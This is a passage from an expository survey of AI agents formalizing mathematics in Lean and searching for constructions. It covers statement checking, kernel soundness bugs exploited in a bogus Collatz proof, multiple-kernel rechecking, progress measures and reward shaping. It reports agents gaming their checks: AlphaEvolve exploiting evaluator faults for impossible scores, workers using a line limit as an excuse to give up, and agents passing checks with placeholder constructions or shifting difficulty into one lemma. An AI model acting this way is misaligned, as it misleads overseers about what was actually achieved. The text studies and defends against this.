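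*TCSAlgBench* (2026) applied a stricter filter to statements from the same field. In one check, a model translated the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and reviewers compared its translation with the original. The other check was for statements that were trivially true. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both had to approve a statement on both checks. Of 398 candidates, 221 (55.5%) passed. The filter may well have removed some faithful statements too, which is reasonable when the aim is a clean collection.

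Human review is more trustworthy, but Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Numina Fuse* that agents now write Lean faster than people can read it. Their software addresses this problem with maps of a project that help a person supervise the agents. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) limits the reviewing by comparing statements with their sources by hand only where a mistranslation seems especially likely. It checks details such as missing assumptions, the order of indices and the strength of the conclusion.

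Freezing the statement before the proof begins also helps. In Chen and colleagues' system, the main theorem and its definitions stay fixed once they pass review, so an agent that gets stuck can't make the theorem easier.

### The proof on paper

A Lean proof of the right statement shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't necessarily confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. It therefore accepts any valid proof, even one that doesn't follow the written argument. If the written argument has a gap, an AI translating it into Lean can fill the gap or use a different argument that avoids it.

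Sometimes the change is harmless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a proof that needs a number C at least as large as two nonnegative numbers, A and B. A mathematician would naturally take the larger of the two, but their agent would take A + B + 1 because Lean's arithmetic tactics handle sums more easily than maxima.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow has a larger mismatch, because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. Lean has checked the formal theorem, so the mismatch is no objection to it, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean checked that step.

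They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder in general than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no algorithm can perform. So no automatic translator can be perfect for every possible text. The proof doesn't show how often a good translator goes wrong on ordinary papers, so the measured rates are more useful for that.

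### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Buzzard's second question is less trivial than it sounds, because AI-generated code can be huge and running it carries some risk. Before trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile.

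Code that compiles today may not compile next year. *The Footprint Moved*, a page on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The repairs left the statements unchanged. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had specified which version of Lean to use.

Successful compilation also doesn't show that the code proves the theorem from accepted assumptions. Besides allowing the placeholder `sorry`, Lean lets a file declare new axioms, which it accepts without proof. An agent could declare the theorem itself an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. To catch this, reviewers can use a single command to print every axiom the theorem depends on, then compare the results with a list of permitted axioms. Most of modern mathematics in Lean needs only three: one says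 that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice. Reviewers also look for a tactic called `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler for part of the checking and so increases the amount of software that must be free of bugs, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes.

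An AI-written file could also define a familiar name or symbol in an unfamiliar way, so that its theorem looks right but means something else. A program called comparator guards against this by separating the statement from the proof. The person who sets the task writes a challenge file containing the theorem and its definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent submits its own file, and comparator checks that both files state exactly the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator can't tell whether the challenge file expresses the intended conjecture, but a person can review that short file without reading the proof.

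Six kernels accepted all 26 of the AI-written website's proof files, but thirteen sentences on the site had overstated what the files prove.

### Flaws in the kernel

A single bug that lets Lean's kernel accept a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1, can make any theorem look proved, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026.

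Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe the flaw as a limited threat. An attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a bad proof accepted by cruder means. People who used comparator were safe.

The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", containing no `sorry`, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file exploited a bug in the kernel, so the conjecture remains open. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it,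 and the developers had a fix ready an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The bug was a programming mistake, and Lean's underlying logic was sound.

Comparator would not have stopped this file, according to Lean's notes on the fix. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also failed to stop it in the version that people first used. That version was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that let the file through. The current version would have rejected it.

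Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the value of independent checkers. Paulson, the original developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and this time the independent checker had failed too. De Moura, Lean's creator, thinks the episode supports independent checking, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. He soon had better evidence, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them. That doesn't fully answer Paulson, because people had gone looking for these bugs and no false theorem that relied on them had been circulating. But it does show that the two kernels mostly fail in different places.

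Lean's August release notes list five bugs that could let a false theorem pass, including the two from July, and one more that possibly could. Two of the five could affect people who used comparator without an external checker. The main danger with all of these bugs was that someone might exploit them deliberately. An ordinary proof doesn't rely on them. Once developers have fixed a kernel, anyone can use it to recheck old files.

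Errors can also occur outside the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was in a low-level text-handling function, and the developers have since fixed it. A check mark in the editor is convenient while someone is writing a proof, but an untrusted file still needs a separate check.

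### Rechecking with several kernels

Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that runs such a separate check. It exports a finished project and runs the official kernel on it again in a sandbox, separately from the rest of Lean. A stricter setting also runs four other kernels. If the kernels give different results, either the proof or one of the kernels has a fault.

One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own reliability (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organization that develops Lean. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

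A proof about con-leche's code doesn't cover the compiler that turns the code into a program, or the software that supports the program while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that this version follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version uses a different compiler, and de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both.

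This argument works best for accidental errors. Two unrelated bugs will rarely let through the same honest mistake, but someone trying to deceive can look for one bug in each program. Kumar's file shows that a single proof can get past two kernels this way. More kernels make that harder, particularly if everyone keeps them up to date. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that developers now have 36 kernels to compare.

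An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs might in principle look for kernel bugs without being asked. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen any agent do this, only publicity stunts in which somebody made an agent look sneaky. But the models have become very good at finding such bugs, so it makes sense to have the defences in place before an agent tries.

### How much doubt remains

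Lean's logic itself could be inconsistent, but few mathematicians worry about this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated a closely related logic into standard set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this extended set theory, which would affect far more than Lean.

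DeMillo and Lipton think the whole approach is misguided. With Alan Perlis, they argued almost fifty years ago that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. They now fault OpenAI's release on grounds of specification, regress and utility. Specification is a real difficulty, as the 38 mismatched theorems show. Regress is the worry that every checker needs another checker. It never disappears entirely, since the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. In practice, though, several independently written programs would all have to accept a false theorem, which is much less likely than a few human referees missing a mistake.

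Their worry about utility is better justified, because a proof that nobody has read adds little to anyone's understanding. In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman says that he believes results people have verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. But most people accept most of mathematics on authority, and several proof checkers that agree are about as good an authority as they could have.

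A passed proof check leaves very little doubt about a theorem with a short statement. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enormous, but the statement needs little more than the zeta function, which Mathlib already defines, so an expert can read the statement in minutes. When people rushed to check the proof in November, they used con-leche. Fermat's Last Theorem is just as easy to state, as long as the statement requires the numbers to be positive. Both theorems now have computer-checked proofs, and readers have less reason to doubt them than most theorems in journals.

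Axiom's system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups as Tau Ceti states it. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is in those 5,600 lines of definitions, and a few specialists could remove most of it by reading them.

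## Measuring progress before a proof is finished

While working on a proof, an agent has to decide which parts to continue and which to abandon. This is difficult because the value of an unfinished proof depends on the part still missing. If a proof needs ten lemmas and the tenth is false, the other nine may be worthless, even though Lean has accepted those nine.

*Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong in a similar way and recovered. The agents had to construct a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, a question in algebra. The standard construction starts with a plane curve, and the agents chose one that didn't work. When two lemmas failed, the agent in charge traced both failures to the curve and switched to a simpler one. It threw away 22 lemmas about the old curve, 19 of which the agents had already proved. The number of proved lemmas therefore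 collapsed only 1.4 hours before the agents finished the proof.

### Open goals and accepted steps

Open goals, the claims that Lean lists as still unproved, are the easiest thing to count. Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. A sensible first step is to treat even n and odd n separately, which turns one goal into two. Both are easy, so the proof is closer to completion even though the count has doubled.

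The `sorry` count can also be low when an agent has achieved nothing. *LeanMarathon* includes a test of Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, on a theorem that answers one of Erdős's problems. After more than 24 hours, Aristotle returned a 24-line file with a single `sorry` in place of the whole proof.

Lean also reports where the first error in a proof occurs, so one could count the tactics before it. Lean has checked that each of these steps is logically sound, but a sound step can still leave a goal that can't be proved. If the goal is a ≤ b, Lean lets a tactic replace it with a < b, since proving that would be enough. If a and b are equal, the new goal is false and further work on it is wasted, but Lean reports no error for the step.

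Sound steps can also fail to advance a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) shows a model's failed attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem, which asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the resulting equations and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic. The call failed because `omega` can't handle a claim about an unknown function. Lean had accepted all the earlier steps, though none had made real progress toward a proof.

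### Learned estimates

A program can also learn from other proofs how to estimate progress. AlphaProof in effect predicts how many tactics remain, and LeanProgress, a 2025 system, does so directly. HyperTree Proof Search, which Meta researchers published in 2022, instead estimates the probability that a goal is provable. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the system multiplies their probabilities, because every subgoal must be proved.

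Multiplying the goals' chances of success makes sense if they succeed or fail independently. Twelve goals with a 90% chance each then have only a 28% chance of all succeeding. But goals in the same proof often depend on the same missing fact. When they do, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all twelve succeed could be as high as 90%.

A model that learns to estimate the remaining steps only from finished proofs gets no examples of false goals. It will probably give a false goal an ordinary estimate, even though no number of steps can prove it. A search that always continues with the goal that has the lowest estimate will also tend to pick goals whose estimates are too low, just as a search over designs tends to pick designs whose scores are too high.

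### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Even an imperfect measure might be useful in training, where the reward at the end of a proof is so rare. Let Φ(s) be any measure of progress, a number for each state s that a proof can be in. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to turn such a measure into extra rewards without changing which behaviour is best. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, the model receives a bonus of

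$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is called potential-based reward shaping, and Φ is the potential.

To see why it works, take the case without discounting, so γ = 1. If an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

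because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Now set Φ to 0 at every end state, whether the agent has finished the proof or given up. The total is then −Φ(s₀). All attempts at a theorem start from the same state, so the bonuses change every attempt's total by the same amount. They therefore change the average reward of every policy (a way of choosing steps) by that amount too, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even if Φ is a terrible measure of progress. A bad Φ can slow down learning, but it can't make failure more profitable than success.

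The condition on end states matters because rewarding abandoned partial proofs can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose a plan has ten lemmas, nine routine and one hard, and let Φ be the fraction proved. A finished proof earns 1. A cautious policy always proves the nine routine lemmas and then gives up. A bold policy tries the hard lemma first and proves it 30% of the time. It completes the proof when it succeeds and otherwise stops with no lemmas proved.

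| Policy | Average reward with no bonuses | With bonuses, Φ = 0 at every end | With bonuses, partial credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If Φ is 0 whenever an attempt ends, the cautious policy earns 0.9 in small bonuses but loses all of it when it gives up. If it could keep the 0.9, training would favour it even though it never proves the theorem, unless the bold policy succeeded more than 45% of the time.

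Similarly, if an agent gets a bonus for each lemma it proves but loses nothing when it discards one, it could keep collecting the bonus by proving, deleting and re-proving the same easy lemma. With the shaping formula, deleting the lemma cancels the bonus.

Shaping can help only training methods that give credit to individual steps. It adds the same amount to every attempt's total, so the group-relative formula removes it when it subtracts the mean.

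### Two experiments with finer rewards

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small prover that can read Lean's error message after a failed attempt and try again. They compared a plain reward for success or failure with three versions that each added a bonus, based on the number of tactics, how much work each tactic automates, or how far each tactic reduced the number of open goals. The table shows the results on miniF2F, the benchmark of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

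| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Plus tactic count | 69.2% |
| Plus automation | 68.0% |
| Plus reduction in open goals | 67.2% |

The test set has 244 problems, so with the bonuses the system solved about two more, one fewer and three fewer. Differences this small don't show much without repeated runs. It is also unclear what the tactic bonus encouraged. Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often mean better reasoning, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

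The bonus for open goals fails to reward useful case splits. A tactic that starts with g goals and leaves h scores 1 − h/g, or 0 if that is negative. A case split increases the number of goals, so it scores 0, the same as a tactic that does nothing.

A bigger limitation is that only successful proofs received bonuses, while a failed proof got the same reward however far it had come. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to prefer some finished proofs over others, but it provides little evidence on whether partial progress should be rewarded.

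Kim and Yun scored the steps of failed proofs as well as successful ones. They trained two models on 10,000 theorems, with a group of four attempts at each. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1 because they build on an invalid step. Every token gets the usual training weight for the proof as a whole. The procedure then adds the tactic's score, minus the group's success rate, to the weight of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

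If one of the four proofs succeeds, the success rate is 0.25, and each tactic in that proof gets an extra 0.75. In the failed proofs, tactics get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from there on. Sound steps in a failed proof only get a slightly smaller penalty, so the method avoids the danger of rewarding abandoned work. If all four attempts fail, the whole-proof weights are all zero, but the group still provides some information because training discourages tactics from the first error onwards twice as strongly as the ones before it.

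The next table gives the results with 64 attempts per problem. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Whole-proof reward only | With tactic scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

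With 32 attempts, adding tactic scores raised results by 0.8 to 1.4 points in all four comparisons. These gains are small, since one point on ProofNet is about two problems and some results have standard deviations of up to a point. But overall, adding tactic scores beat the plain reward in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other, and the extra scoring adds almost no computation because Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

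How the tactics were scored mattered about as much as scoring them at all. STP-Lean's score on miniF2F fell from 59.2% to 58.2% when Kim and Yun stopped penalizing everything after the first error, and to 57.8% when they spread the credit over all of a tactic's tokens. With tactic scores but no whole-proof reward, the model reached 56.8%, almost the same as its starting score.

Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping but don't claim its guarantee. They are right not to, because they construct Φ by working backwards from the end of each attempt. The starting state therefore gets a different potential in different attempts, and the telescoping argument works only if that potential is the same in all of them. Their model of progress also assumes that every error-free step raises the chance of success, but replacing the goal a ≤ b with a < b is an error-free step that can reduce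 that chance to zero.

### Plans with a hundred lemmas

On a long project, the natural measure is the share of planned lemmas that the agents have proved. *LeanMarathon*'s agents, which turn research papers into Lean, work from a plan in the form of a Lean file that gives each lemma a formal statement, a plain-language explanation and a list of the earlier lemmas it needs. One agent writes the plan from the paper and another checks the target theorems. Many worker agents then run in parallel, each trying to prove one lemma whose prerequisites already have proofs. If a worker finds a fault in the plan, it reports the fault and a repair agent changes the plan.

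The finished plans for three projects contained 44, 111 and 147 lemmas and theorems. The largest includes all 44 from the smallest, so the agents proved 258 different results. But nobody knew these totals in advance. The paper proves one theorem in the largest project in about 62 lines, with no separate lemmas, but the final plan split the proof into about 84 lemmas. The agents needed 22 lemmas where the paper says only that "an induction gives" a result.

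The number of proved lemmas can also go down. When a repair changes a statement, any proof that no longer compiles reverts to a placeholder. This happened to 12 finished proofs in the largest project. The repair agent reopened one lemma in 10 of that project's 40 rounds.

The difficulty was also concentrated in a few places. In the project with 111 lemmas and theorems, all 16 fault reports concerned two parts of the argument, and nothing else got stuck. When Aristotle tried the same paper, it stopped after 40 hours with two `sorry`s left, in those same two parts. By a simple count it had nearly finished, but it had not proved the deepest parts of the paper.

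The rate of repairs may be a better sign of progress than the share of lemmas proved, which means little while the plan is still changing. In the largest project, the repair agent was active in 24 of the 40 rounds but in none of the last nine, when the plan had stopped changing and the workers were completing it. This is only one project, and a quiet period could also mean that the workers have stopped noticing faults.

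In an earlier version of the system, a crude line limit distorted the work. Workers could declare a lemma impossible to formalize if the estimated length of its proof exceeded a certain number of lines. They started to use this as an excuse, reporting that a proof "exceeds 1000 physical lines". After about twelve days, the project had 12,910 lines of Lean and 26 `sorry`s, and had proved none of its four target theorems. The later version finished the same paper in about three days with 8,513 lines.

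In the later version, a worker can give up only if it finds a concrete fault, such as a false statement or a counterexample. The designers also let the repair agent read the original paper. Before that, it had invented mathematics that the paper never used. Because the designers made both changes at the same time, the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

A lemma count also assumes that the lemmas are worth proving. The system rejects any lemma that no later result uses, which stops agents from filling the file with irrelevant mathematics but not from proving lemmas that are empty. In one project that needed number theory missing from Mathlib, the agents represented a number field by a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. This compiled and passed all the automatic checks, but the project got stuck later, when the geometric part of the proof needed an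 actual number field. The cause was a wrong formal statement in the middle of the proof, where people are less likely to look for one than in the main theorem.

### Asking why an attempt failed

Maestro, the system that abandoned the 19 proved lemmas, relies much less on counting. Several agents, called provers, work on different lemmas at once. A prover that fails has to report which approaches it tried, why they didn't work and what fact it was missing. It also has to judge whether the problem is confined to its lemma or lies in the larger plan. If it thinks the lemma is false, it supplies a counterexample checked in Lean. Provers on long tasks also send progress reports, each with a partial proof that compiles.

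A single coordinator agent reads all the reports and decides what to do. If several lemmas fail because the same fact is missing, it can add that fact once for all of them. If agents keep splitting a lemma and one of the pieces is always as hard as the original, the problem is probably higher up in the plan. The coordinator can then send other agents to look for a different route, or discard part of the plan as it did with the curve.

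Maestro's instructions are to judge progress by "mathematical leverage, not activity, tree size, or `sorry` count", because many easy lemmas around one hard gap can leave almost the whole theorem unproved. Google DeepMind's agents had this problem when they worked on the Erdős problems and moved the entire difficulty into one helper lemma. In Maestro, a separate AI judge reviews each proposed split and sends it back if it moves the difficulty in the same way. The coordinator must also be suspicious when a prover claims to be one lemma away from success.

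Li and colleagues tested Maestro, without web access, on 48 theorem statements from recent research papers. Using Claude Opus 5, it proved 34, while the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, proved 19. Two of the 48 statements were false, and Maestro disproved both. Across all its benchmarks it disproved 22 statements, most of which were false because of mistakes in the formalization.

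Splitting theorems into lemmas could have produced the improvement even without a coordinator. To test this, Li and colleagues built a version that splits a goal whenever a prover fails, and splits the pieces again if necessary, but never diagnoses a failure or revises the higher-level plan. They tested it on FATE-X, a set of 100 hard algebra problems.

| Model | Ordinary coding agent | Splitting without a coordinator | Maestro |
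|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 | 76 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 72 | 84 |

Splitting alone made hardly any difference. This is good evidence that coordination as a whole helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the failure reports, because the coordinator can also launch extra searches and give a difficult lemma a larger budget.

Token use also complicates the comparison. On problems that the ordinary agent solved in one or two of three runs, one Maestro run used fewer tokens than the three ordinary runs together. On problems where all three runs had failed, Maestro's successful proofs with Claude Fable 5 took a median of 2 million tokens. More ordinary runs might have solved some of these problems, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per run fails three times in a row 73% of the time. Some of Maestro's advantage on the hardest problems may therefore come from using more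 tokens.

The reports can also reveal a fault outside the proof. In one case, agents had to write a program for a standard problem about flows in networks and prove it correct. The program passed every test, but the agents had trouble proving some lemmas about it, and a prover eventually found a network on which the program violated its specification, which handled repeated connections in an unusual way. The coordinator sent this example to the agent that had written the program, and with Claude Opus 5 the agents then proved the corrected version.

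### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, an average of about 2,700 a day. No person could have followed the work theorem by theorem, so the agents needed some other way to keep track.

They used Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. It keeps all the project's statements in a single tree linked by Lean proofs, records which theorems depend on which, and organizes the work into "missions" that agents can take on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated one another's work. The shared record therefore measured progress and also let agents see which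 results already existed and which were still needed.

Anthropic's technical report describes a team of Claude agents that wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. The report shows progress by marking when Claude finished a few notable theorems, including Mazur's theorem, a deep result about elliptic curves.

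These milestones measure progress better than the number of theorems proved, because mathematicians already knew how they fit into the proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the agents followed a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The project needed Mazur's work to rule out certain points on the elliptic curve that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce. Once Lean had accepted that part, it was complete, regardless of how many lemmas it had taken. An agent working on an open conjecture can also set milestones, but it has to guess which ones will be part of a proof.

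## Scoring mathematical constructions by number

Some mathematical problems ask for an object, and a program can compute how good any proposed object is. An agent working on such a problem gets a graded score, as an agent designing antennas does, but the score doesn't depend on a physical simulator's approximations.

Suppose you draw two random numbers independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and add them. The problem known as the first autocorrelation inequality is to find how low you can make the peak of the sum's probability density by choosing the distribution. The peak can't be below 1, because the sums are spread over an interval of length 1. The problem has applications in number theory.

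To make the score computable, cut the interval into n equal parts and give the distribution a constant height on each, a₀ to aₙ₋₁. The peak is then

$$\frac{2n\,\max_k \sum_{i+j=k} a_i a_j}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}$$

Two parts of equal height score 2. With heights 2 and 1, the sums in the numerator are 4, 4 and 1, so the score is 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78. An agent can lower the score further by using more parts and adjusting their heights.

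### A population of programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent for problems of this kind. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs any program it receives and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
2. Language models write altered versions. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies better ideas.
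3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The programs and their scores go into the database, which determines what later prompts contain.

This is a genetic algorithm, like the one that designed NASA's antennas, except that a language model makes the mutations. The model can replace one optimization method with another, whereas a random edit would usually break the program.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve, one of which is search mode. In this mode, each program is a search procedure that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Its score is that of the best object it finds. Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, but a single call can produce a program that tries millions of candidates cheaply. Broad searches tend to score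 best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. The drawback is that the final object may come from a chain of specialized programs that is hard to interpret.

In generalizer mode, the program must produce a construction for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but a program that scores well may contain a general pattern, or it may work only at the sizes tested. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement, which uses 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the obvious one. But the evaluator had tested only perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45², and the program's results were inconsistent at other sizes.

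### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported on all of them, including some they attempted only briefly. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several. The table lists four improvements and one failure.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the sum (lower is better) | 1.510 | 1.5032 | at least 1.28 |
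| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | at least 0.379005 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | at least 2.4345 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | at most 868 |
| Sequence with discrepancy 2 (longer is better) | 1,160 | 380 | 1,160 |

The minimum overlap problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two halves so that no difference between members of the two halves occurs too often. A difference basis is a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The kissing number is how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The last problem concerns a sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the running total of every d-th term from the start stays between −2 and 2, inclusive.

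Advice from people made a large difference. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found a sequence of length only 200, but it reached 380 after a suggestion to try functions with a multiplicative pattern. It beat the record for difference bases only after its users showed it code for a standard construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that it always did better when an expert on the problem used it. They think it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

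AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture in graph theory, and found none. This is weak evidence that the conjectures are true, because AlphaEvolve can fail to find an object that certainly exists, as it did on the sequence problem, where it got only a third of the way.

### Measuring distances instead of counting contacts

One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement simply by its number of touching pairs, with 21 as the goal, is another case of Minsky's "Mesa Phenomenon". Nearly every candidate scores 0, because a random arrangement almost never has any contacts and a small movement almost never creates one.

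Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimized

$$\sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2$$

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between axes i and j. When a pair moves from a distance of 2.1 to 2.01, its contribution falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the number of contacts is still 0. The search can therefore tell that the movement helped, and they report that it was faster and more successful as a result.

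The two scores can also rank arrangements differently. If 20 pairs touch and the last distance is off by 0.5, the sum of squared errors is 0.25. If all 21 distances are off by 0.05, no pairs touch, but the sum is only 0.0525. The second arrangement is probably closer to a solution, because closing the last gap in the first one would disturb the other contacts.

AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. An exact solution requires zero, but other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist, and similar methods could turn a near-solution like this into a proof. With eight cylinders, the search got no lower than 0.003. A possible reason is that eight cylinders have only 26 adjustable quantities to meet 28 conditions, while seven have 22 quantities and 21 conditions. Neither the search result nor this count proves that eight are impossible.

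A graded score can also make an impossible goal look nearly reached. In another problem, the goal was to place 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points in the plane so that no k of them form a convex polygon, and the score was the number of convex polygons formed by k of the points. AlphaEvolve got the number down to one for every k up to 8. For k up to 6, one is the best possible score, because mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible.

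### Scores that are too good to be true

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluator. On the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that caused errors in the evaluator's numerical integration and so got an impossibly high score.

A second loophole came from how the evaluator approximated a curve. The task was to find the fewest triangles a graph can have for each proportion of possible edges present. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines, and the score was the area underneath. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this as much as possible, and its score came out smaller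 than the area under the true curve.

Checking a condition at only a few points creates the same kind of leak. Suppose a function must be non-negative on the whole interval from 0 to 1, but the evaluator checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it equals −1 halfway between them and is negative on half the interval. Halving the spacing would catch this function but not cos(40πx).

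A bound on the slope closes the gap. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the grid spacing is h, every x lies within h/2 of a grid point, so

$$f(x) \ge m - \frac{Lh}{2}$$

where m is the smallest value on the grid. For cos(20πx), L is 20π, or about 62.8. The bound is 1 − 3.14 = −2.14, so the evaluator can't certify the function. It has to derive L from the formula for the function, because the slope of cos(20πx) happens to be zero at every grid point. The bound can also reject good functions when the grid is coarse. The function 1.1 + cos(20πx) never falls below 0.1, but it fails with 11 grid points. With 316 points, Lh/2 is just under 0.1 and it passes.

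Interval arithmetic instead computes with whole ranges of numbers. If x lies between 0 and 0.1, then 20πx lies between 0 and 2π, and its cosine lies between −1 and 1. This range includes negative values, so the program splits the interval and tries again. For x between 0.04 and 0.06, the cosine lies between −1 and −0.8, which proves that the function breaks the rule. If the lower end of every range is at least 0, this proves that the function is non-negative. The program rounds every range outward, so rounding errors can't cause a false acceptance.

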